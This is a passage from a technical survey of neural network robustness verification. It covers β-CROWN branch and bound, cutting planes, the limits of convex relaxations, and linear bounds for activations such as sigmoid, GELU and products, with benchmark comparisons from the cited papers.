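If both multipliers are 1/2, all the other terms cancel and the bound is w ≥ 0, which is exact. For a neuron split to the negative side, the method adds βz instead of subtracting it. In the backward pass, the coefficient of each split neuron gains one extra term. Every nonnegative β gives a sound bound, so the verifier can tune the multipliers and the slopes together by gradient ascent, for which Wang and colleagues used 20 steps.

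With the best slopes and multipliers, and with the hidden ranges held fixed, β-CROWN provably gives exactly the optimum of the LP with split constraints. Some cases are impossible, such as those that require one neuron to be positive and another negative when both always receive the same input. The lower bound can then grow without limit as the multipliers grow, so the verifier soon discards the case. Once every unstable neuron has a fixed sign, the bound is a concave function of the multipliers, and gradient ascent with a suitable step size finds its maximum. Branch and bound with β-CROWN is therefore complete without an LP solver.

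### Many cheap bounds against a few tight ones

LP solvers typically solve subproblems one at a time on a CPU. A backward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and all subproblems share the same network weights, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound hundreds or thousands of subproblems at once. Each bound may be looser than the LP's, but the verifier can compensate by splitting further.

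Batching only partly explains the speedup. Xu and colleagues tested batching and slope tuning separately and together on CIFAR-10 networks with 3,172 to 6,244 ReLUs, using an LP-based verifier as the baseline. Batching with untuned slopes ran at 0.89 to 0.96 times the baseline's speed, because the bounds were so loose that splitting barely improved them. Tuned slopes without batching were 2 to 10 times faster than the baseline, and the combination was 4.5 to 44 times faster.

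Wang and colleagues report the following averages over 100 properties of the smallest of these networks, with a limit of one hour per property. (BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing the next neuron, explained below. The first two rows come from earlier papers, so the hardware differs.)

| Bounding method | Splitting rule | Average time | Branches explored | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP solver | BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,000 | 36% |
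| α-CROWN on a GPU | BaBSR | 695 s | 120,000 | 17% |
| β-CROWN on a GPU | BaBSR | 226 s | 510,000 | 6% |
| β-CROWN on one processor core | FSB | 249 s | 7,900 | 4% |
| β-CROWN on a GPU | FSB | 118 s | 208,000 | 3% |

With the same splitting rule, β-CROWN explored more than 2,000 branches per second, while the LP-based verifier explored about one every two seconds. β-CROWN also outperformed the LP-based verifier on a single core, so its advantage doesn't depend on a GPU. Timeouts distort the comparison between β-CROWN's average times on the GPU and the single core, which differ by only a factor of two. If each timeout counts as a full hour, the three on the GPU account for 108 seconds of its 118-second average. Under that assumption, β-CROWN averaged about 11 seconds on the GPU and 110 on the single core for the properties it solved.

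To explore so many branches, Wang and colleagues accepted looser bounds. After each split, they updated the range of the split neuron but did not recompute the ranges of the other hidden neurons. This was faster overall for most networks.

Branch and bound is useful even when it stops early, because the worst bound among the remaining subproblems is still valid for the whole problem. On 200 MNIST images at ε = 0.3, an LP with α-CROWN's ranges reached a certified accuracy of 14.0% in 40 seconds per image, and α-CROWN alone matched this in 2.7 seconds. β-CROWN with splitting reached 70.5% in 21 seconds, while an attack showed that no verifier could exceed 76.5%. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, the LP certified 21.5% in 977 seconds per image, the same as plain CROWN achieved in half a second. Splitting raised this to 46.5% in 32 seconds.

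### Splitting the input instead

A verifier can also split the input box into smaller boxes. This shrinks the ranges of all hidden neurons at once, which tightens their relaxations and makes some neurons stable. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a loop in which the verifier takes a batch of boxes from a stack, bounds them in parallel, splits each unproved box in half, and returns both halves to the stack. A GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at a time.

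The running example shows how the two kinds of splitting compare.

| Split | Subproblems | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| z₁ | 2 | 3 |
| x₁ at 0 | 2 | 2.67 |
| x₁ and x₂ at 0 | 4 | 2.5 |
| z₁ and z₂ | 4 | 2 (exact) |

The first input split tightens the bound, while the first neuron split does not. But with input splitting the bound never reaches 2, because some box always touches the corner (1, 1), where z₂ changes sign. On that box, the bound is 2 + s/2, where s is its side length. Neuron splitting removes this error because it splits exactly where the ReLU bends.

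The choice between splitting inputs and splitting neurons usually depends on the number of inputs. Xu and colleagues note that the computation needed for input splitting grows exponentially with the input dimension. Halving every dimension of a CIFAR-10 image once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Input splitting is much better suited to control systems with a handful of state variables, where it also has the advantage of working with any nonlinear function the verifier can relax.

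The simplest rule cuts the longest side of the box. Li and colleagues often prefer to multiply each side's length by the absolute value of that input's coefficient in the linear bound, and cut the side with the largest product. This isn't always better. For the bound y ≤ x₁ + 2, the rule would choose x₁ because the coefficient of x₂ is zero, but cutting x₂ at 0 gives the same 2.67 because it also narrows the ranges of the hidden neurons.

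### Choosing which neuron to split

If the verifier chooses a poor split near the top of the search tree, it may repeat almost the same work in both halves. BaBSR gives each unstable neuron a quick score, computed from its range and the biases, that estimates how much splitting it would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB) shortlists neurons by these scores, tries splitting each one, and keeps the split with the best resulting bounds. In the table above, switching from BaBSR to FSB cut β-CROWN's average time from 226 to 118 seconds. Another approach trains a graph neural network to choose the neuron. With LP bounds, this reduced the average number of branches on the same properties from about 1,000 to 565, but the network must be trained in advance and may not suit problems unlike its training data.

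FSB tries only one split ahead. In the running example that is too short-sighted, because splitting z₁ alone or z₂ alone leaves the overall bound at 3, and only the pair brings it down to 2. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, simulate two successive splits for each shortlisted neuron. To combine the scores S⁺ and S⁻ of the two branches, they use

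S⁺S⁻/(S⁺ + S⁻ + 1),

which favours balanced splits. If a split makes nine other neurons stable in one branch and one in the other, it scores about 0.8. Five in each branch gives about 2.3. The simulations are expensive, so they use lookahead only near the top of the tree and then return to a cheaper rule.

Davis and colleagues added lookahead to two verifiers. In α,β-CROWN, which combines the GPU methods described here, lookahead made proofs that needed branch and bound 15 to 24% faster than with FSB on six image networks, and solved two more instances. In Marabou, which runs on ordinary processors, it raised the number of solved instances on one benchmark from 30 to 47 out of 235. The gains were uneven. On four MNIST networks with 500 instances each, the change ranged from three fewer solved to eleven more. Lookahead increased Marabou's time on one easy problem from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds,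 but reduced the time on one hard problem from 538 to 66 seconds.

### Cutting planes

Splitting doubles the number of subproblems, whereas a cutting plane tightens the relaxation without creating any. To use one, give each unstable ReLU an indicator s that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. The constraints

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ us, a ≤ z − l(1 − s)

describe the ReLU exactly as long as s is 0 or 1. Together with the affine layers they form a mixed integer program (MIP), which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Letting s take any value between 0 and 1 turns this back into the triangle relaxation. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that rules out some of the fractional solutions but no whole-number ones. It can link neurons in different layers, which relaxing one neuron at a time cannot do.

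*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents GCP-CROWN, which adds arbitrary cutting planes to the backward pass. Each cut gets a nonnegative multiplier, much as each split condition does in β-CROWN. An ordinary MIP solver generates the cuts on the CPU, with branching switched off, while the GPU runs branch and bound. On the oval21 benchmark, GCP-CROWN verified twice as many instances as the best tool of the 2021 competition.

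On large networks, the MIP solver may not return any cuts before time runs out. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, obtain cuts from the search itself with a method called BICCOS. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any violation must then lie elsewhere, so the inequality s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1 can be added to every other subproblem. (Unlike an ordinary cut, this one does exclude real inputs, but the property already holds for them.)

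In the running example with the property y < 2.5, the verifier proves the case z₁ < 0 at once, which gives the cut s₁ = 1. By symmetry, a second search tree that starts with z₂ gives s₂ = 1. With both cuts, the only remaining case has y = 2x₁ ≤ 2. BICCOS grows several shallow trees like these before the main search. It also tries to shorten each cut by dropping neurons that were not needed for the proof, since a cut with fewer neurons excludes more. Zhou and colleagues report that the method finds hundreds of useful cuts during a search. It also solved more instances than the other leading verifiers on benchmarks that included CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks too large for the MIP-based cuts.

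According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 version of α,β-CROWN includes both kinds of cuts and GenBaB, which extends splitting to other nonlinear functions.

### Clipping the input domain

Bound propagation also produces linear inequalities that a verifier can use to discard part of the input box. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses them to remove inputs for which the property is already proved or which don't belong to the current subproblem, and to tighten the ranges of hidden neurons directly. It does this with a specialised GPU procedure instead of an external solver. The method gave tighter bounds on several benchmarks and could significantly reduce the number of subproblems.

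The first use is easy to reproduce in the running example. The bound y ≤ x₁ + 2 means that y can reach 2.5 only if x₁ ≥ 0.5, so the verifier can discard three quarters of the box. On what remains, z₁ and z₂ both lie in [−0.5, 2], and their upper lines become 0.8z + 0.4. The new bound is

y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4,

which proves y < 2.5 without splitting anything.

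## What convex relaxations cannot prove

In the running example, the true maximum of y is 2, but even a linear program (LP) that keeps the whole triangle around each ReLU leaves the upper bound at 3. A large class of methods has limits of this kind, and there are several ways around them.

### The single-neuron barrier

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and the convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, asked how tight a convex relaxation can be if it treats each nonlinear layer separately and uses only the range [l, u] of each input. The tightest such relaxation bounds the activation from below by the largest convex function that never exceeds it, and from above by the smallest concave function that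 never falls below it. For a ReLU, this gives the triangle.

CROWN, DeepPoly and the dual method of Wong and Kolter all relax the triangle LP further, so their bounds can be no tighter than the LP's. Salman and colleagues proved that a different dual has the same best bound as the LP, even though it starts from the exact ReLU instead of the triangle.

α-CROWN's bounds in the last section were tighter than an LP's, but only because that LP used loose ranges for the hidden neurons. To find the true limit, Salman and colleagues solved two LPs for every hidden neuron, one for each end of its range, and then one for each wrong class. With 1,000 processor nodes working in parallel, their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years.

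The table gives their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The attack column shows the share of test images that an attack caused the network to misclassify, and the last two columns show the share that each method failed to certify. The exact solver had a time limit of one hour. Where it ran out of time, the true error is known only to within a range.

| Training | ε | Attack | Exact solver | Best triangle LP | Wong and Kolter's bound |
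|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Against Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Against Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

In the first row, the best LP removed at most 40% of the gap between Wong and Kolter's bound and the true error. In the last row it removed 95%, so the barrier hardly matters there, though that network also misclassified 39% of the unperturbed images. Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii with the smallest perturbations that an attack found on ten images per dataset. For MNIST networks with ordinary or attack-based training, the attack's radius was 1.5 to 5 times as large. (Some of that difference may come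 from the attack, which need not find the smallest perturbation.)

### Bounding several ReLUs jointly

The triangles in the running example ignore the fact that (z₁, z₂) always lies in the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2. To see how much this loses, note that 2·ReLU(z) − z = |z|. The triangle's upper line, 2a ≤ z + 2, therefore only says that |z| ≤ 2. Adding the two upper lines gives |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 4, twice the true limit. If we write the diamond's own inequality in terms of the ReLU outputs instead, we get

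2a₁ + 2a₂ − z₁ − z₂ ≤ 2,

and so y ≤ 1 + x₁ ≤ 2, which is exact.

*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh et al., 2019) introduces k-ReLU, a method that finds such inequalities automatically.

1. Compute linear bounds for the layer's inputs with DeepPoly.
2. Divide the unstable neurons into groups of k, putting those with the largest triangles together.
3. For each group, bound every sum of its inputs with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. This gives 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities, which enclose the group's inputs in a polytope (a region with flat sides).
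4. Cut the polytope into up to 2ᵏ pieces according to the signs of the inputs. Every ReLU in the group is linear on each piece.
5. Compute the convex hull of all the pieces together with their ReLU outputs, and add its inequalities to the LP.

Singh and colleagues measured the volume of the box enclosing the outputs of an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons. The volume was 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with the triangle relaxation, 5.1 × 10⁷ when neurons were relaxed jointly in pairs, and 3.0 × 10⁵ when they were relaxed in groups of three. The network has ten outputs, so using pairs made each output's range about five times narrower on average, and using groups of three narrowed it by a further factor of 1.7.

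Exact convex hulls take too long to compute for large groups, or for many small ones. In *PRIMA*, Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) use an approximate convex hull algorithm that runs in polynomial time. PRIMA splits each group's polytope, bounds the activations on the pieces, and reassembles the pieces in steps, so that each step needs a convex hull in fewer dimensions. This lets it handle up to 100 times as many groups, typically of three to five neurons, and the groups can overlap. Müller and colleagues report that it verified up to 14% more images on ReLU networks than earlier methods, and verified a self-driving network with more than 100,000 neurons within a few minutes.

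### Relaxing a neuron together with its inputs

The barrier assumes that the relaxation of a ReLU involves only its input z and its output a. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, still relax one neuron at a time, but they include all the values that enter the sum z. In the running example, their formula gives two upper bounds for each neuron:

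a₁ ≤ 1 + x₁ and a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂

a₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ and a₂ ≤ 1 − x₂

The triangle's upper line for a₁, (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, is the average of the first pair of bounds, so it is looser than the tighter of the two wherever they differ. Adding the second bound on a₁ to the second bound on a₂ cancels x₂ and gives y ≤ 2. This bound is exact, even though no inequality used to derive it involves both ReLUs.

A neuron with 20 inputs can have up to 1.8 million of these inequalities, too many to list, so Tjandraatmadja and colleagues add them only when needed. Their algorithm finds the inequality that a candidate solution violates most, in time proportional to the number of inputs. OptC2V adds these inequalities to the triangle LP in three rounds. FastC2V doesn't need an LP solver. It runs a backward pass, reconstructs the neuron values that gave the bound, replaces upper lines that are loose at those values, and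 runs the backward pass again.

They tested both on the first 1,000 test images, leaving out those the network misclassified. The table gives the number of images verified, with the average time per image in brackets. The results for kPoly, which combines k-ReLU with DeepPoly, come from Singh and colleagues, who reported average times of 40 seconds to 8 minutes on other hardware.

| Method | MNIST, 6 × 100 | MNIST, 9 × 200 | MNIST, small convolutional | CIFAR-10, small convolutional |
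|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 162 (0.9 s) | 359 (2.8 s) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7 s) | 392 (57 s) | 274 (5.3 s) | 390 (15 s) |
| Triangle LP | 201 (51 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 242 (23 s) | 373 (38 s) |
| OptC2V | 429 (137 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 436 (55 s) | 398 (105 s) |
| kPoly | 441 | 506 | 347 | 399 |
| Not broken by an attack | 842 | 911 | 746 | 482 |

On all four networks, FastC2V verified more images than the triangle LP in much less time. But every method fell far short of the table's last row, and OptC2V took almost an hour per image on the deepest network. On a larger convolutional network with certified training, the LP verified more images than FastC2V (743 to 691).

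### Relaxing only a few neurons jointly

Multi-neuron bounds take so long to compute that it may be better to use them only where they help most. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) first runs DeepPoly, then scores the unstable neurons with a rule adapted from branch and bound. It chooses two or three neurons from one layer and bounds sums and differences of their outputs, corrected for their inputs. To tighten each joint bound, the method recomputes it for every combination of the neurons' signs and keeps the loosest result, which holds in all cases. LPs then use these bounds to narrow the ranges of the other neurons. The procedure repeats up to ten times.

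Shmuel and Katz added partial multi-neuron bounds to Marabou as a first step before splitting, and kept DeepPoly for the subproblems because repeating the new step there would have taken too long. Out of 344 robustness queries on small MNIST networks, with a limit of 235 minutes each, Marabou solved 301 with partial multi-neuron bounds, 202 with DeepPoly alone and 94 with multi-neuron bounds for nearly all neurons. The average times were 619, 751 and 4,622 seconds respectively, but they aren't directly comparable because each average covers only the queries that version solved.

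Most of the gain came from a few networks. On one with eight layers of 100 leaky ReLUs (which scale negative inputs down instead of setting them to zero), the number of queries solved rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. On a similar network with five layers, it rose only from 97 to 100. Easy queries often took longer than before. On a network that also contained products and a softmax, joint bounds for nearly all neurons solved all 36 queries in an average of 6,485 seconds, while the partial method solved 29 in an average of 54 seconds.

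### Semidefinite relaxations

The conditions a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0 describe a ReLU exactly, but the last contains products. A semidefinite relaxation replaces every product of two neuron values with a new variable and puts these variables in a matrix Z. It then requires only that vᵀZv ≥ 0 for every vector v, which any matrix of true products satisfies. Because Z has an entry for each pair of neurons, it can preserve relations that separate triangles lose. In the running example, the standard version gives y ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, between the triangle's 3 and the exact 2. But according to Salman and colleagues, the triangle can give a better bound when a layer has only one neuron.

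Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, study a tighter version, the doubly non-negative relaxation. It describes each ReLU by a and a − z, which are both non-negative, so it also requires every entry of Z to be non-negative. On small random networks, it was exact in all but two of the instances they tested. But a standard solver ran out of memory on a toy network with eleven hidden layers of eleven neurons each. Zhang and colleagues therefore write Z as the product of a much smaller matrix and its transpose, which is faster for larger networks. This makes the problem nonconvex, so the solver can stop at a value that is not a valid bound. Checking for this currently requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original. Nobody yet knows whether the relaxation stays nearly exact on larger, trained networks.

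### Can a different network avoid the gap?

Different ReLU networks can compute the same function, and some are easier to bound than others. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) ask which functions have at least one network whose bounds are exact on every input box.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2022 that for interval analysis, even |x| has no such network. We can see why by working backwards from the output. On a small interval [−δ, δ], |x| reaches its maximum at both ends. The output neuron adds up several terms, and interval analysis adds up their maxima, so the upper bound is exact only if every term also reaches its maximum at both ends. Close to zero, each term consists of straight pieces, so it must be either constant or V-shaped, and at least one must be V-shaped. That V comes from a neuron in the previous layer,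 and the same reasoning applies to it (with minima instead of maxima if its weight is negative). Repeating this argument leads back to a first-layer neuron whose input would have to be V-shaped, which is impossible because every input to that layer's neurons is a straight line in x.

This result rules out exact bounds, but close bounds are still possible. An earlier theorem, from 2020, shows that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are within that tolerance of the function's true range.

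The triangle handles |x| easily. On [−1, 1], the upper lines of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to exactly 1. Baader and colleagues proved that the triangle can be exact for every convex piecewise linear function of one variable. With two variables, it already fails for the maximum,

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

On the square [0, 1] × [0, 1], the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. The bound is reached at the corner (1, 1), where the ReLU's input is 0. Any convex region around the ReLU's graph must contain the midpoint between (−1, 0) and (1, 1), so it allows an output of 1/2 at input 0. Adding x₂ = 1 gives 1.5. At the centre of the square the input is also 0, but x₂ is only 1/2, so an output of 1/2 gives a sum of 1, which does not exceed the true maximum. The triangle depends on x₁ and x₂ only through their difference, so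 it allows the same outputs at both points.

Representing the maximum with both ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), in any proportion, gives the same bound of 1.5. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network for the maximum has exact triangle bounds on every box. Yet the maximum's range on a box is trivial to find by evaluating it at two corners, because it never decreases in either input.

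k-ReLU doesn't help here, since the network has only one unstable neuron. Including x₂ in that neuron's relaxation does help: the inequality ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂ gives an upper bound of 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that this also works for the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1, if the network computes it two at a time.

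### Why joint relaxations are still incomplete

Mao and colleagues also consider the tightest possible layer-by-layer relaxation, which takes the convex hull of all the inputs and outputs of a whole layer. They construct a network on which even this fails. For x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1], let

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5), u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

and let later layers compute f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. If u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. Otherwise at least one of them is zero. In either case f is at least 1. But the network can reach both (2, 0) and (0, 2), so any convex set around the possible pairs (u₁, u₂) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where f = 0. Constraints on later layers cannot remove this point, because they do not involve the original inputs. The lower bound is therefore at most 0, and no such relaxation can prove f > 0.5, although it is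 true.

Scaling up the output weights makes the error as large as we like. Relaxing several consecutive layers together does not solve the problem either, unless those layers make up the whole network. If a method handles, say, 90% of the layers at a time, we can separate the two halves of the example with layers that just copy their inputs, adding enough of them that the method never covers both halves at once. Mao and colleagues extend the result to sigmoid and tanh networks, and have checked all their proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

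They also prove that for any ReLU network and any input polytope, some equivalent network has exact bounds under the whole-layer relaxation. In the example, we can replace f with 1 + ReLU(f − 1). This leaves the output unchanged, since f is never below 1, but raises the lower bound to 1. We must already know the exact minimum to write this network down, so this is not a practical verification method.

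Mao and colleagues contrast this with the triangle's failure on the maximum, but the rewritten network only has to work for one input set, whereas Baader and colleagues' theorem requires exact bounds on every box. For one fixed set, the same trick makes even interval bounds exact. On the unit square, m = max(x₁, x₂) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − m), and interval analysis gives this expression the exact range [0, 1]. The maximum without this trick is better evidence for the stronger relaxations, because they bound it exactly on every box when they include x₂.

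### Consequences for branch and bound

A verifier that relies on one convex relaxation will fail to prove some true properties, however much computation it uses. Such failures are common in practice. In the first row of Salman and colleagues' table, the best triangle LP failed to certify 26% of the images, and the exact solver proved that the network was robust on about half of these. But a verifier that uses branch and bound can eventually prove any true property, because the method is complete, and the limits of the relaxation only affect how many cases the verifier needs.

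Tighter relaxations can reduce the number of cases that branch and bound has to check. To guarantee an exact range for y in the running example, branch and bound with triangles has to split both neurons, which gives four cases, while the whole-layer relaxation needs no split. Mao and colleagues proved that, if both methods must guarantee exact bounds, the whole-layer relaxation never needs more cases than a single-neuron relaxation in the worst case, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. This comparison leaves out the time spent on each case, and computing the convex hull of a large layer is intractable. GCP-CROWN's cutting planes are one compromise, since they add some joint constraints to the fast GPU search without computing any convex hulls.

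## Linear bounds for other activations, products and pooling

The backward pass works for any activation that lies between two known lines, not just the ReLU. To support a new activation f, a verifier therefore needs only a rule that takes a range [l, u] and returns two lines with

m₁z + b₁ ≤ f(z) ≤ m₂z + b₂ for every z in [l, u].

The range contains infinitely many points, so the proof may look like the hard part. It becomes much easier once we pick the slope first, as Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, point out. For any slope m, the lowest valid upper line has the offset

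b = max over z in [l, u] of [ f(z) − mz ].

If f is differentiable, this maximum lies either at an end of the range or at a point where f has slope m. When there are only a few such points and we can compute them all, checking them and the ends of the range is a complete proof. The lower line works the same way with the minimum.

### Sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. It is convex (bends upwards) for negative z and concave (bends downwards) for positive z, with an inflection point at 0. Tanh is the same curve stretched and shifted, tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, so the same bounding rules apply to both. There are three cases, depending on whether the input interval lies below 0, lies above 0 or contains 0.

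- If u ≤ 0, the curve is convex on the whole range. The chord, which joins the two end points, lies above it, and every tangent lies below it.
- If l ≥ 0, the curve is concave, so the chord is the lower line and any tangent can be the upper one.
- If l < 0 < u, the upper line should touch the concave part without cutting through the convex part. The lowest tangent point s that achieves this is the one whose tangent passes through the left end of the curve, so that σ(s) − σ(l) = σ′(s)(s − l). A binary search finds s. If s lies beyond u, the chord is the upper line. Otherwise the tangent at any point from s to u is valid. The lower line is the mirror image.

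The tangent in the last case is a valid upper bound because it lies on or above the curve on both halves of the range. Where the curve is concave, it lies below all its tangents. Between l and 0, the curve lies below its own chord, and the tangent is at or above both ends of that chord. The search for the tangent point doesn't have to be exact, because a point slightly larger than s still gives a sound bound.

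Suppose we replace both ReLUs in the running example with sigmoids. Their inputs still range over [−2, 2], and the search gives s ≈ 0.917, where the slope is about 0.204. With the offsets rounded outward, the two lines are

0.204z + 0.472 ≤ σ(z) ≤ 0.204z + 0.528.

On the shorter range [−2, 0.5] the tangent point would lie outside the range, and the upper line would be the chord.

### What "tightest" means for one neuron

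Most rules choose the lines that enclose the smallest area. The area under a line is the width of the range times the line's height at the midpoint, so the upper line should be as low as possible at the midpoint. On [−2, 2] the midpoint is 0, where the tangent at 0.917 is the lowest upper line. Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *LinSyn*, acknowledge that the ideal measure would be the precision of the whole analysis. That precision depends on every neuron in the network, so in practice people use a local measure instead.

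The table shows what this can lose in the running example. It gives upper bounds on one sigmoid, a₁ = σ(x₁ + x₂), and on the sum of the two sigmoids, y = σ(x₁ + x₂) + σ(x₁ − x₂), for three choices of tangent point.

| Upper line touches σ at | Bound on a₁ | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.917 (smallest area) | 0.935 | 1.463 |
| 1 | 0.928 | 1.462 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 1.552 |
| True maximum | 0.881 | 1.462 |

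The line with the smallest area does not give the best bound in either column. The maximum of a₁ occurs where the input to its sigmoid is 2, so the line should touch the curve there. But the maximum of y occurs at (1, 0), where the input to both sigmoids is 1. The solution is to tune the tangent points, as α-CROWN tunes ReLU slopes. All three lines still give a much better bound on y than IBP, which gives 1.762.

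CROWN and DeepPoly use different lines to bound sigmoid and tanh, and neither choice is always better. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) lists results for 100 MNIST images per network. CROWN verified 53 images and DeepPoly 30 on a sigmoid network with six layers of 100 neurons, but on a tanh network of the same shape, CROWN verified 18 and DeepPoly 38. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that each per-neuron definition of tightness it examined is superior only on specific networks. The paper's own approximations increased certified radii by up to 251%.

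### GELU, sine and other functions that turn around

The GELU activation, common in transformers, is z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. It looks like a smoothed ReLU, but it falls to about −0.17 near z = −0.75 before it rises. Interval propagation is therefore unsound if it evaluates GELU only at the end points. On [−2, 0], for example, this gives about [−0.05, 0], which excludes the minimum of −0.17.

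GELU also has two inflection points, at −√2 and √2, and is convex only between them. If the range lies on one side of zero, it contains at most one of them, and Shi and colleagues treat the curve like a sigmoid. If the range includes zero, they use the chord as the upper line, which is valid even when it spans both inflection points because Φ never decreases. For the lower line, they use two binary searches to find the points where the tangent passes through each end of the curve. The tangent at any point between these two points is valid, so this line is tunable too.

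A wide input range can contain many of sine's inflection points. Fixing the slope m of the linear bound first keeps the number of checks small. The offset of the upper bound is then the maximum of sin z − mz over the range.

- If m is at least 1 or at most −1, the function never turns around, so its maximum is at an end of the range.
- If m is strictly between 0 and 1, it has a local maximum once per period, at arccos(m) + 2πk. Each is lower than the one before by 2πm, so only the first one in the range matters.
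- If m is strictly between −1 and 0, the local maxima rise instead, and only the last one matters.
- If m = 0, they all have the same height, and any of them will do.

Kern and colleagues derive these cases and similar formulas for other functions. For the sigmoid, a point where the slope is m must satisfy σ(z) = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − m), which gives two candidates. For tanh, the condition is tanh(z) = ±√(1 − m).

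### Products

A product xy has two inputs, so it needs planes instead of lines. Let x lie in [a, b] and y in [c, d]. Then x − a and y − c are both nonnegative, and so is their product. Multiplying out (x − a)(y − c) ≥ 0 gives the first of the following inequalities, and the other combinations of end points give the rest:

xy ≥ cx + ay − ac

xy ≥ dx + by − bd

xy ≤ dx + ay − ad

xy ≤ cx + by − bc

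These are the McCormick planes. The backward pass can use only one lower and one upper plane at a time. The smallest-volume rule doesn't determine which to use, because the two lower planes enclose the same volume, as do the two upper planes. Shi and colleagues mix the tied planes, giving weight α to one and 1 − α to the other. Any such mixture of two valid bounds is also valid, so α becomes another parameter to tune.

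No lower or upper bounds can be tighter than these planes if x and y vary independently. They can be very loose if x and y are the same variable. Take q in [−1, 1] and bound q·q. The two lower planes become

q² ≥ −2q − 1 and q² ≥ 2q − 1.

At q = 0, both planes and every mixture of them give a lower bound of −1, although q² is never negative. The planes don't use the fact that the two factors are equal, so they must also hold for x = 1, y = −1, whose product is −1. This is the dependency problem of interval arithmetic again. Bounding the square as a single function avoids it, because q² is convex and its tangent at 0 gives q² ≥ 0. Splitting the range at 0 also works, because the first plane becomes q² ≥ 0 on [0, 1] and the second does on [−1, 0].

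Several modern activations are products, such as Swish, which is z·σ(z). Paulsen and Wang give an example on [−1.5, 5.5] in which a tool bounds σ(z) first and then the product. The resulting lower line is roughly −0.15z − 0.5. At z = 5.5, the line is at about −1.3, while Swish is about 5.5.

### Division, square roots and max pooling

Division reduces to a product, x/y = x·(1/y). For positive y, the function 1/y is convex, so the chord bounds it from above and any tangent bounds it from below. The McCormick planes then bound the product. The computed range of y must stay away from zero. If loose bounds from earlier layers make that range reach zero, there is no finite bound on the quotient, even if the true y is always safely positive.

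The square root is concave, so the chord is the lower line and a tangent is the upper one. The tangent can touch anywhere except at zero, where the curve is vertical. For a given slope m > 0, it touches at 1/(4m²). (Softmax and layer normalisation in transformers combine several of these operations, and a later section treats them.)

Max pooling returns the largest value in a small patch of neurons. Any single input is a valid lower bound on the output, and a natural choice is the input with the highest lower bound. The simplest upper bound is a constant, the largest of the inputs' upper bounds. If one input's lower bound is at least as high as every other input's upper bound, the output equals that input and no relaxation is needed.

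The constant bound does not depend on the inputs, and sometimes a sloped plane is better. For two inputs in [0, 1], both 1 and x₁ + x₂ are upper bounds on the maximum. At (0, 0), x₁ + x₂ is exact, while the constant gives 1. The ReLU version of the maximum in the last section leads to the average of these bounds, (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 over the input range, although the largest true value is 1, as the constant gives.

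### Deriving the rules automatically

Someone had to derive and prove each of these rules, and people keep inventing activations. Paulsen and Wang's tool LinSyn needs only the activation function's definition, and it finds an upper bound as follows.

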